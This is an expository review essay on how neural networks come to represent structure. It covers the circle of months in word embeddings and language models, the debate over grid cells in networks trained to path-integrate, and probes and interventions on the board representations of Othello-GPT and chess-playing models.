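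Karkada and colleagues derive the general case from a model in which each word is most strongly associated with one time of year. The model's eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while deleting the month pairs changes only 144 matrix entries, so with enough seasonal words the deletion hardly matters. In practice, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not restore it. These experiments edited a matrix of counts. Nobody retrained a language model on text without pairs of months, though the theory clearly predicts what would happen.

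### What the loss requires here

For word embeddings, given these word counts and enough dimensions, the loss provably requires the time of year to be linearly decodable, but it doesn't require the circle to be round. The usual form of word2vec learns two vectors per word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context, and the loss depends only on the products of word vectors with context vectors. Stretching all the word vectors in some direction and shrinking the context vectors to compensate therefore leaves the loss unchanged. The circle becomes an ellipse, but a linear probe can still read the month from it. Karkada and colleagues get a round circle by assuming particular starting weights.

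No such proof exists for language models, but their loss also favors such a representation. A good model must give "snow" a higher probability relative to "beach" in text about December than in text about July. The logarithm of that ratio is a weighted sum of the final vector's entries, as with the legal moves on the five-position line, so the last layer must encode some seasonal information linearly. Gurnee and Tegmark's scores levelled off around the middle of the network, and this argument doesn't cover layers that early.

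Barenholtz's main experiment measures how much of the map is available without a language model. Barenholtz ran the same kind of probe on fixed vectors for the places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark had used. GloVe vectors come from word co-occurrence, and Barenholtz averaged them over the words in each name. Wikipedia2Vec also has a vector for each Wikipedia article, so people or places that share a name have separate vectors. Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B are language models.

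| Vectors | $R^2$, latitude and longitude | Typical (median) error | $R^2$, year of death | Typical (median) error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48, 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one per article | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77, 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

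On places, the article vectors match Pythia's $R^2$, but their typical error is twice as large. $R^2$ depends heavily on the largest errors, so it can hide a big difference in typical error. The comparison also favours the article vectors in one respect, because each vector already belongs to a specific Paris or Alexander, while a language model has to work out which one a name refers to. Still, fixed vectors that nobody would credit with understanding geography reach an $R^2$ of about 0.8.

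This greatly weakens the map as evidence of deep understanding. We should expect a good probe score whether the model understands geography or has only absorbed which words go together, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Llama's greater precision is better evidence, though a richer record of word associations might also produce it. The map can still be accurate even if the model learned it only from word associations. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), a philosophical paper, argues that where word statistics mirror relations in the world, a model that learns the statistics acquires a structure that maps onto the world, at least in limited domains.

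### Context

A fixed vector for "May" has to combine the month with the verb. In Gemma, the vector for "May" on its own stayed out of place on the circle of months through all the layers. When Karkada and colleagues used the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded from layer to layer. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain this, because it covers only fixed vectors. The circle may come from word counts, but the network has to use the rest of the sentence to determine whether a word belongs on it.

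Context matters even more when the prompt itself determines where things are. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Llama 3.2 sentences such as "The cup is above the table". The model could not work out where this particular cup is from word counts. Linear probes recovered the spatial relation almost perfectly, but the relation was a word in the prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising "above". Tehenan and colleagues also found that the vector for "above and right" was close to the sum of those for "above" and "right" after they reduced the activations to a few dimensions (cosine similarity 0.99), but much less close in the full space (0.39).

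### Do models compute with the circle?

A model that represents the months as a circle could add four months by rotating a third of the way around it. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, tested whether models use such circles for calendar arithmetic. They gave three models prompts such as "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 right and Mistral 7B got 125. GPT-2 got only 10, although it also has circles for days and months. A model can evidently have the circle without being able to do the arithmetic, which is what we would expect if the circle comes from word statistics.

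In the two models that could do the task, Engels and colleagues moved the activations at the month's token to another month's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all of the layer's activations at that token with those for the other month. So the models read the month from the circle. But the experiment changes only which month the question is about, and that should change the answer whatever method the model uses to add.

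Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B does the addition. To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, rather than rotating around a circle of months. The addition happens around layer 18, at the last token of the prompt, but a probe could not reliably find a circle for the answer there until layers 22 to 25.

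Interventions support this account. When Feucht and colleagues copied part of the activations from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from a month question into a sum made the model output the predicted number more than 60 per cent of the time, counting cases where it added an extra 100 (such as 114 for 14). The model also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September and would have the same position on a circle of months.

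In layer 18, 28 neurons do most of the adding for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent. These neurons work with circles that have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. None of the circles has the period of 12 expected from the co-occurrence of months.

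## Grid cells in networks trained to track position

The circle of months came from the statistics of text. Researchers found another pattern made of waves in networks trained to navigate. This pattern is a lattice that also exists in the brains of mammals, and several groups concluded that navigation itself produces it. Later experiments traced the lattice mainly to the output format the researchers had chosen for the networks.

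Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at one spot or a few scattered spots. Grid cells, in the nearby entorhinal cortex, fire at many spots that form a regular triangular lattice across the whole floor. Each point has six nearest neighbours, so neuroscientists call the pattern hexagonal. Grid cells are grouped into modules. The lattices within a module have the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift. The spacing grows by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.5 from each module to the next.

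Neuroscientists think grid cells help with path integration, which means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+v_t\,\Delta t$$

Here $x_t$ is the position at time $t$, $v_t$ the velocity and $\Delta t$ the length of a time step. An animal can track its position this way in the dark, without landmarks. From 2018 on, several groups trained recurrent networks to do the same and reported grid cells among the hidden units. Banino and colleagues wrote in *Nature* that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". If so, the task would explain why mammals have grid cells.

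To track position, a recurrent network that receives only velocities has to carry its position in its hidden state, for the same reason as with the walker on the line, so decoding position from that state would be unsurprising. But the lattice is only one possible format for that information, and two numbers, one for each coordinate, would also work. The claim about grid cells was that the task favours the lattice.

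### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested the claim by training more than 11,000 networks. Each network received a starting position and a series of velocities from a simulated walk in a square arena 2.2 metres wide, and had to output its position at every step. The researchers used four types of recurrent network and varied the activation function, optimizer, dropout rate, random seed and, most importantly, the target, meaning the form in which the network had to give its position.

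A network passed the position test if its error was below 10 centimetres. The test for grid cells was lenient. A network counted as possibly having them if even one hidden unit had a grid score above 0.8. This score measures how well a map of a unit's activity matches itself after a turn of 60 degrees. Some units passed with maps that showed a roughly triangular blob that didn't repeat. The researchers also concentrated their search on settings that had produced grids before, which favoured the claim they were testing.

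Most networks learned the task, but few had even one unit that passed. The target made the difference:

| Target | What the network has to output | Lattices in the hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Cartesian | Two coordinates | None |
| Polar | Distance and angle from a fixed point | None |
| Gaussian | For each of many output units, a bump of activity around that unit's own spot | No more than in smoothed random noise |
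| Difference of Gaussians, equal heights | A bump minus a wider bump of the same height | None |
| Difference of softmaxes | A bump surrounded by a ring of suppression | Often, if the width is right |

In 2018, Cueva and Wei reported lattices, mostly square, in networks trained to output plain coordinates, but Schaeffer and colleagues found neither square nor hexagonal lattices with that target.

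The last two rows of the table show a mismatch between papers and code. Several papers that reported grid cells described their target as a difference of Gaussians with equal heights, but their code used a difference of softmaxes. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the target described in the papers, no grids appeared. They then tried other heights, searching densely in the range where theory predicts lattices. Only one of 1,086 runs produced higher grid scores than the difference of softmaxes, and two more runs with the same settings but different random seeds did poorly.

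### Why this target favours a lattice

The output units in these networks imitate place cells. Let $c_i$ be the spot that belongs to output unit $i$, $\sigma_E$ the width of its bump and $\sigma_I$ the larger width of the surround. The difference of softmaxes is, in essence,

$$p_i(x)=\frac{e^{-|x-c_i|^2/2\sigma_E^2}}{\sum_j e^{-|x-c_j|^2/2\sigma_E^2}}-\frac{e^{-|x-c_i|^2/2\sigma_I^2}}{\sum_j e^{-|x-c_j|^2/2\sigma_I^2}}$$

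Each fraction adds up to 1 over all the output units, so the bump and its surround cancel in total.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, explained how such a target affects the hidden units. The network's outputs are weighted sums of its hidden units, so the most useful hidden pattern is the one that accounts for the most variation in the target. This pattern can be found from a matrix of how similar the target outputs are at each pair of positions. If all the bumps are alike and evenly spread, the similarity depends only on the distance between the two positions. As with the months, the eigenvectors of the matrix are then waves, and the most useful is the one with the largest eigenvalue.

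The best wave depends on the shape of the bump. With a plain Gaussian bump, a fast wave has both crests and troughs inside the bump, and they cancel out. A slower wave cancels less, so the best pattern is completely flat, not a lattice. If a ring of suppression surrounds the bump, a flat pattern also cancels out, because the ring offsets the bump. Fast waves still cancel inside the bump, so the best wave is in between, with a crest over the bump and troughs over the ring.

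The best wavelength therefore grows in proportion to the width of the bump. In a large arena with $\sigma_I=2\sigma_E$, the formula gives a best wavelength of about $6.5\,\sigma_E$, which is 78 centimetres for a bump of width 12 centimetres. Equal heights fail under the same formula because subtracting a wider bump of the same height leaves zero at the centre and negative values everywhere around it, so the flat pattern is again the best.

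Waves of the best length are equally useful in any direction. Two at right angles add up to a square lattice, and three at 60 degrees to one another can add up to a hexagonal one. If hidden units can't have negative activity, the hexagonal lattice has an advantage because it dips less far below zero. Two waves of height 1 at right angles range from −2 to 2, while three that line up at a common crest range from −1.5 to 3.

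### The task or the target?

None of this reasoning involves movement, and experiments support the theory on that point. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) compared two recurrent networks with a feedforward network that receives place-cell activity and doesn't path-integrate. All three developed square lattices when the bumps were broad and had no surround, irregular patterns when the bumps had a surround, and hexagonal lattices when the researchers also ruled out negative values.

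The grid lattice can disappear when researchers change the target but keep the task, and it can survive without the task if the target stays the same. An experiment that combines path integration with a difference-of-softmaxes target can't show whether the task or the target produced the grids, because we would expect grids in either case.

The target doesn't explicitly contain a lattice, since each output unit has only one bump. A lattice is an efficient way to produce many such bumps. But the researchers chose the bumps, and networks trained on other targets tracked position just as well. It is also slightly too strong to say that the target forces a lattice, because some networks learned it to a low error without forming grids. When the target used a difference of softmaxes, a modest change in width could remove the grids.

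The choice of target also determined details of the grids that researchers might have taken for predictions about the brain. The width of the target's bump set the grid spacing, as the theory implies. Almost every network had only one spacing, while a rodent has several modules with different spacings. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the output units more like real place cells, giving each unit several bumps of different widths, the networks still tracked position accurately but their grids disappeared.

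### The reply and what followed

Sorscher and colleagues (2023) say that hexagonal grids require a surround and a ban on negative activity, which they call simple biological constraints. They also accept that the existence of grid cells doesn't imply path integration, citing the feedforward network as a counterexample. The two sides agree on much of the mathematics, but disagree about whether the constraints are natural, how fragile the result is, and whether "networks trained to path integrate" is a fair description of what produced the grids.

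Sorscher, Ganguli and colleagues replied to the criticism in November 2022. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) describes the reply and responds to it. According to that paper, Sorscher's group read the criticism as an accusation of undisclosed fine-tuning, and argued that their theory already explained when grids should and shouldn't appear. It also reported that grids were robust to the width of the bump, and released code in which plain Gaussian targets produced lattices.

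The robustness test covered widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, whereas the original criticism covered 8 to 20. It also used networks with 4,096 hidden units rather than 1,024. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their wider test with 4,096 units, and the grids were as sensitive to width as before. The lattices from Gaussian targets were square and came from a more elaborate network, with a dropout rate of 50 per cent in the relevant layer. With little or no dropout, the lattices disappeared, but the network tracked position just as well.

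These reruns answer the two specific claims well, but they also weaken the case for using the theory to predict what training will produce. The theory predicts that preventing negative activity will favour hexagonal lattices over square ones. In Schaeffer and colleagues' networks, this constraint raised the scores for both, and the square scores rose more.

In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), Schaeffer and colleagues checked two of the theory's assumptions against recordings of real place cells and found that neither was likely to hold. The first is that individual place cells have a suppressive surround. The second is that the population as a whole represents all positions in the same way, whereas real place cells cluster around walls, landmarks and rewards.

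### A verdict from 2026

Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, review two decades of theory and agree partly with each camp. They don't think the need for special settings rules the theory out, since the brain could use those settings. They take the objection about the target's shape more seriously, because the theory needs the surround, but plain Gaussian bumps fit real place cells better. They call the theory "at best, part of the solution".

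Path integration also has a role that the dispute had obscured, which is to align the lattices. The same kind of target can produce hexagonal lattices without path integration, but in two orientations, 30 degrees apart. Adding path integration aligns them, as in a real module. If all lattices in a module are shifted copies of one another, the active cell and the direction of a step determine which cell should fire next, wherever the animal is. Rotated lattices would break this rule.

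Dorrell and Whittington conclude that networks learn grid cells robustly if they must path-integrate, encode position well and keep neural activity low and non-negative, although the exact conditions remain unclear. In their own calculations, place cells are the best code whenever there are more neurons than positions to distinguish, with or without path integration. Several grid-cell modules appear only when neurons are scarce, the network must path-integrate, and the loss stops rewarding it for separating positions that are already easy to tell apart. Schaeffer's group trained networks with a loss of this kind in 2023 and obtained several modules without any place-cell target. Dorrell and Whittington's review favours a theory they helped to develop, but researchers on both sides of the debate read drafts of it.

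It is also unclear whether trained networks use their grid cells to track position. When Sorscher and colleagues switched off the units with the highest grid scores, their network could no longer track its position, while switching off the lowest-scoring units had little effect. Dorrell and Whittington describe later studies in which networks relied on units active in parallel bands and could track position without their grid cells.

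The introduction to *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* still states, without the qualification, that recurrent networks trained on path integration develop grid-like activity.

### Matching recordings from the brain

Supporters also argued that these networks predict brain activity. Nayebi and colleagues (2021) used linear regression to predict the activity maps of neurons in the mouse entorhinal cortex from those of a network's units. The best networks predicted the maps almost as well as neurons from other mice did.

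This regression is a linear probe with a recorded neuron's activity as its label, and like other linear probes, it tends to fit better when the activations have more dimensions. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effective number of dimensions by the participation ratio, $(\sum_r\lambda_r)^2/\sum_r\lambda_r^2$, where $\lambda_r$ is the variance along the $r$-th principal direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and 10 if it is spread equally over ten. Networks with higher ratios predicted the mouse neurons better. The researchers call this preliminary evidence, and a correlation across a handful of network types can't establish that the higher ratios caused the better predictions.

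Sorscher and colleagues' own control is more telling. They generated random activity maps that shared only the averages and correlations of recorded maps, and these random maps predicted the activity of a rat's neurons about as well as another rat's neurons did. A network can therefore pass this test without navigating.

### Spatial cells without navigation

Other kinds of spatial cell can arise without a navigation task or a special target. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love looked for them in networks built to recognise objects in photographs. They placed a simulated animal in a virtual laboratory and recorded what it would see from 289 positions, facing 24 directions at each. They fed these images to several vision networks, some trained on photographs and some with random weights. They then trained linear probes to predict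 the animal's position, its heading and its distance from the nearest wall.

The probes worked on positions outside their training set. Even when the network was untrained, they beat guesses that ignored the images. Many units also met standard criteria for place cells, head-direction cells (which fire when an animal faces a certain way) or border cells (which fire near walls). Removing the units that best met the criteria barely affected the probes, and removing the same number of units at random had a similar effect.

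As with other random-network baselines, the input explains much of this result. The view changes smoothly as the animal moves or turns, so the images already contain information about its position. Only the probes were trained on positions, so one reviewer was wrong to object that this training had turned the vision networks into navigation systems.

Other objections from the published reviews are stronger. Most of the place-like units also depended on which way the animal faced, so they may have responded to a particular view of a wall. Many real place cells depend much less on direction, and real spatial cells keep working in the dark, where a vision network would have no input. Removing units without hurting a probe also doesn't show that an animal could navigate without the corresponding cells. Luo, Mok and Love answer that they offer a null hypothesis, not a model of the brain. On that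 reading, researchers who find place-like units in a trained network have reason to check an untrained one first.

The reviewers also noticed that the analysis omitted grid cells. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) reports grid-like activity in feedforward networks trained on non-spatial tasks. But a high grid score means little by itself. Sorscher and colleagues found that the units Banino and colleagues had presented as grid cells in 2018 scored no higher than smoothed random noise.

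## The board in Othello-GPT

Grid cells depended largely on a training target that researchers designed. Othello-GPT's training target contains only moves, so any representation of the board in its activations must come from the loss, the data, the architecture or the probe.

Othello starts with four discs in the centre, black on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4 (letters give the row, numbers the column). Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that a straight line of the opponent's discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's own. The line can run along a row, column or diagonal, and every disc in it changes to the player's colour. If Black opens at C5, the white disc on D5 lies between C5 and E5 and turns black. White then has three legal replies: C4, which traps D4; C6, which traps D5; and E6, which traps E5. A player with no legal move passes,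 and most games last 60 moves.

One move can flip discs several squares away, and a disc may change colour many times.

### Playing legal moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained two versions of the same eight-layer network on Othello, one on 20 million random games and the other on championship games. They had about 140,000 championship games and kept a fifth of them for testing. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time after training on random games and 5.17 per cent after training on championship games, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

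To rule out memorization, they trained another network on 20 million random games, none of which opened at C5. This excluded a quarter of all possible games. On test games that included the missing opening, only 0.02 per cent of the network's top predictions were illegal.

The top prediction is a lenient test, because the network has to find only one legal move. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability that the random-games network gives to illegal moves. The total grew as the game went on and reached 7.1 per cent at move 58. If the network spreads the rest evenly over the legal moves, the probability on illegal moves adds $-\ln(1-0.071)\approx0.07$ to the loss at that move. The network is very good, but late in the game it falls measurably short of the optimum.

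### Probes for black, white and empty

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error across all layers, in per cent.

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time. Probes on the untrained network have a much lower error rate, because the random layers preserve enough of the move list to show which squares are occupied.

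The probe's hidden layer lowered the error on the untrained network only slightly, from 26.7 to 25.4 per cent. A probe of this size evidently can't compute the captures from the information that the random layers preserve. This makes it less likely that the probe computed them entirely by itself on the trained network, although the trained layers might have supplied partial results that the probe then completed.

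Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's score with a "floor", the score one can get from a simple part of the input, and a ceiling, the score one can get from all of it. For Othello, Garg's floor is the score one gets by assuming that every disc keeps the colour it had when it was placed. The linear probe for black and white scored below this floor, so its 80 per cent accuracy gives no evidence that the network had computed any captures.

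### Editing the board

To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues took 2,000 positions and changed one square in each. They adjusted the activations $x$ in small steps, each of which brought the probe's answer closer to the new board $B'$:

$$x' = x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L(p_\theta(x),B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probe, $\mathcal L$ its error and $\alpha$ the size of a step. Editing one layer was not enough, because later layers still used unedited information from earlier positions in the game. In an example from the paper, the next layer restored the old disc. The researchers therefore repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth to the last.

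They then took the network's $N$ most likely moves, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves on this list and the legal moves missing from it. In 1,000 positions that legal play can reach, they found an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Each illegal move on the list displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and at most 6 positions in 100 had any.

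The other 1,000 edited boards were ones that no legal game can produce. On these, the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. A network that had memorized which moves go with which positions would have had no stored moves for these boards. The result suggests that the later layers process each square separately and combine the squares by something like the rules of the game.

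### Mine and theirs

Li and colleagues concluded from the poor accuracy of linear probes that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way. Nanda and colleagues overturned this conclusion by relabelling each disc according to whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). Linear probes for these labels were right 90.9 per cent of the time on the earliest activations tested and 99.6 per cent in a late layer.

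The failure of the first labels follows from a little algebra. Let $c$ be 1 for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, and let $t$ be 1 when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. Then

$$m = c\,t$$

is 1 for "mine" and $-1$ for "theirs". Suppose the network has one direction for $m$ and another for $t$. To recover the colour, a probe has to compute $c = m\,t$, which is a product. If all four combinations of $m$ and $t$ are equally common, half of the discs with $m=1$ are black and half are white, and the same is true for $m=-1$, $t=1$ and $t=-1$. No weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ can then separate the colours. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which is probably why Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes worked.

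The linear result was weak because the probes were trained to predict the wrong variable, the colour of each piece. Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as "projecting our preconceptions", since black and white seem natural to someone looking at the board. The same network plays both sides, so if it represents pieces as "mine" and "theirs", it can use one set of rules for legal moves for both players. This format is convenient but not required, because a network could also learn the rules separately for each colour.

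Linear directions also made the edits simpler. Adding a multiple of the "mine" or "theirs" direction to the residual stream changed the predicted moves as reliably as the earlier step-by-step method, averaging 0.10 errors against 0.12. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the linear result as answering the worry that a nonlinear probe had computed the board itself. It is a good answer, because a linear probe only takes a weighted sum, which can't carry out a series of captures. By Garg's measure, the linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" covers 92 per cent of the distance from the floor to the ceiling.

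Nanda and colleagues' untrained baseline is less convincing. Their linear probe on a random network was right only about 35 per cent of the time, whereas guessing the most common content of each square at each move number is right 61.8 per cent of the time. A properly trained probe should at least match that guess, which ignores the particular game, so the untrained scores in Li and colleagues' study are the fairer comparison.

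### How much of the board does the loss require?

Whether a move is legal depends only on the board and whose turn it is, and in random games legality is the only thing to learn. A network can't determine whether a move traps a line of discs without some information about who owns them. It needs this information for its current output and can't get it from a plain sum over the move list. Any network that predicts random games almost perfectly therefore all but needs some usable information about the board. Anyone who knew that this network plays legally in unfamiliar games should have expected a suitable probe to beat the untrained baseline by a wide margin.

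The loss does not require the whole board, however. A move is legal if it traps discs in any of eight directions, so once a network finds one such line for a square, the other seven directions can't change whether the move is legal. Different boards can also allow exactly the same moves.

Nanda and colleagues found signs that the network doesn't always need a complete representation of the board. For each position, they looked for the first layer where the probes got every square right. They also applied the network's output matrix to each layer to look for the first one that ranked all the legal moves on top. From about move 30, the legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. The same happened when the probes only had to be right about the squares that make each move legal. Late in the game, few squares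 are empty and many of those are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough.

The order in which the board and the legal moves appear across the layers also helps test gjm's suspicion that a probe might only be reconstructing the board from the legal moves. That explanation fits positions where the moves appear first. It fits the first half of the game less well, because the complete board appeared no later than the moves in that half, and often earlier. The comparison isn't conclusive, since the output matrix may miss legal moves that an early layer encodes in another format.

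Edits to the board still worked in the second half of the game, leaving 0.11 errors on average, compared with 1.99 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for finding legal moves, or that early layers make a rough prediction which later layers refine using the board. In either case, the network's predictions of legal moves don't all depend on a single finished representation of the board, and the loss doesn't require them to.

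The loss also doesn't require the middle layers to represent the board linearly. As with the walker on the line, it forces a linear form only for legality, in the last layer. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes on the fifth layer could separate legal from illegal moves, which is close to what the output already guarantees. Their probes also distinguished three kinds of illegal move: moves on occupied squares, moves that trap nothing, and moves that only the opponent could make. A network that gives all illegal moves a probability near zero doesn't need these distinctions for its output. The first kind is easy to detect from the move list, but the third requires information about what the opponent could do.

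### Random games and championship games

If legal play requires a representation of the board, a network that makes more illegal predictions may represent the board less accurately. The two networks in Li and colleagues' study fit this pattern. The network trained on championship games made more illegal predictions than the other (5.17 against 0.01 per cent), and the best probe for its board made more errors (9.4 against 1.7 per cent).

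Training on championship games also rewards a network for learning which legal moves strong players prefer, which training on random games does not. Li and colleagues measured how much changing each square in the network's internal representation of the board altered the probability of its top move. In the random-games network, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too, as we would expect if it had learned some strategy.

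It is tempting to conclude that strategic games teach a network less about the rules, but the championship network also had far less data. The random-games network trained on about 180 times as many games. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, make it possible to separate the two explanations. They trained seven language models on Othello, among them GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral, using different numbers of games. These are the shares of illegal top predictions for models that started from random weights:

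| Training games | Championship | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 4.8 to 17.7 per cent | 23.7 to 37.8 per cent |
| All available | 3.6 to 5.7 per cent | Below 0.1 per cent |

With 20,000 games of each kind, all seven models made fewer illegal predictions on championship games than on random ones. Human players repeat openings and favour certain moves, so a model can probably find a legal move by following familiar patterns. Random games have far fewer of these patterns. The championship network's higher error rate in the original study therefore seems to come mainly from its smaller data set.

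A network trained on championship games can predict legal moves fairly well even if its representation of the board is unreliable. Cao and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues, in which such a network accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced a small fraction of the network's moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games became invalid. A network trained on random games did not have these problems. How strongly training pushes a network to represent the board thus depends on how many shortcuts the data allow and how close the network comes to predicting only legal moves.

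### Does agreement between seven models strengthen the case?

Yuan and Søgaard say their results provide "considerably stronger evidence" than earlier work that language models learn the Othello board. They learned a linear map from one model's features to another's and measured how similar the features were afterwards, rather than training probes for the board. The cosine similarity between pairs of models ranged from about 0.69 to 0.97. They also found that squares close together on the board had similar vectors.

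These measurements are weaker evidence than probes and interventions. Two models that process the same move lists could have similar features without either representing the board, and the reported comparison includes no untrained models. The compared models had also seen only 20,000 games each, and models trained on that many still made illegal predictions at least 23.7 per cent of the time on random games, so a shared and accurate board can't explain their similarity. The nearness of neighbouring squares may come from which moves tend to occur together, much as the circle of months comes from word counts. Li and colleagues found a jumbled version of the board's grid even in the weights of probes for an untrained network.

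If better measurements did find the same board in all seven models, the original finding would be more reliable, but the result would also support the objection to it. If the loss requires a representation, we should expect to find it in every network with a low enough loss, whatever the network's size and design.

### Chess and checkers

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that the championship Othello network had seen too few games. Human chess games are much easier to find, so Karvonen trained networks on 16 million of them from the website Lichess. The networks read each game as a string of characters and learned to predict the next character. The larger network, with 16 layers, produced legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time.

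A linear probe classified each square as one of 13 possibilities (empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour) with 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.7 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. Training on human games can therefore also produce an accurate representation of the board, at least in chess. To test whether the network used this representation, Karvonen erased the piece it was about to move by subtracting that piece's direction from the residual stream. After this edit, 92.0 per cent of the network's moves were legal on the board without that piece, compared with 40.5 per cent when the activations were unchanged. The edit was less precise than those in Othello, and in one example it also blurred the positions of other pawns.

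The same discount applies to the chess board as to the Othello board. The result for player skill is more interesting. A linear probe distinguished games by weak players (below 1550 on the Elo rating scale) from games by strong ones (above 2050) with 90.5 per cent accuracy, against 69.3 per cent for the untrained copy. A network could play legal chess without estimating the players' ratings. But strong players choose different moves from weak ones, so the estimate reduces the loss on human games.

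Adding a direction for high skill also made the network play better. Its win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish rose from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent in games that began from positions reached by 20 random moves, but only from 69.6 to 72.3 per cent in games from the normal starting position. One explanation Karvonen offers is that random opening moves resemble weak play, so the network continues in that style until the edit raises its estimate of the players' skill. Someone who knew only the loss might have predicted that the network would estimate skill, but would have found it much harder to predict that adding one direction could more than double the win rate.

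The evidence from checkers is weaker and less consistent. In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) trained small networks on 22,607 human games and on 16 million random ones. In the eight-layer network trained on human games, a linear probe classified the 32 playable squares with at most 86.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.7 per cent for an untrained network. A one-layer network scored slightly lower after training (72.6 per cent) than an untrained one (76.1 per cent). The researchers carried out no interventions.

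Their strangest result is that the eight-layer network trained on random games produced very few legal moves, yet the probe recovered its board with up to 87.2 per cent accuracy. A network can evidently play poorly even when a probe can partly decode its board. But the legality test was strict. The researchers let the network write whole games and stopped counting at the first invalid character, so a network that got most characters right could still score badly. The Othello network only had to choose one legal square at each point in a real game.

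### Surface statistics or a bag of heuristics

Li and colleagues presented their experiment as a test of whether language models rely on "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that don't reflect the process behind the data. Many readers have taken the result as evidence against that view. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats Othello-GPT as having learned a hidden model of the game's rules and board. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that findings about how networks work internally make it increasingly hard to claim that language models only match superficial patterns. They would count a network that tracks a changing situation as having one kind of understanding, but add that such mechanisms exist alongside cruder ones.

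How strongly the Othello board supports this position depends on what "surface statistics" means. The network played legal moves after an opening it had never seen, which is already strong evidence that it wasn't relying on memorized sequences, but a large set of local rules could also produce an accurate board.

There is good evidence that Othello-GPT uses local rules. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues traced a neuron in an early layer that follows a rule about four particular squares. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule doesn't apply to other parts of the board. It also produces errors because it doesn't depend on who owned B4 and C4 before the move, and later layers have to correct these errors.

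Other neurons detect patterns that make a particular move legal. Lin and colleagues count 1,036 such patterns in Othello. Neurons in just three of the network's layers detect about three quarters of them almost perfectly. The researchers' best guess is that the network has learned many independent rules of this kind, but they can't rule out that it has also learned a more compact method.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* extends this work with decision trees, which predict a neuron's activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In the fifth layer, these trees predicted the activity of 913 of 2,048 neurons well (an $R^2$ above 0.7). Replacing neurons of this kind with their trees barely affected the network's ability to play legal moves, while removing the neurons made it much worse.

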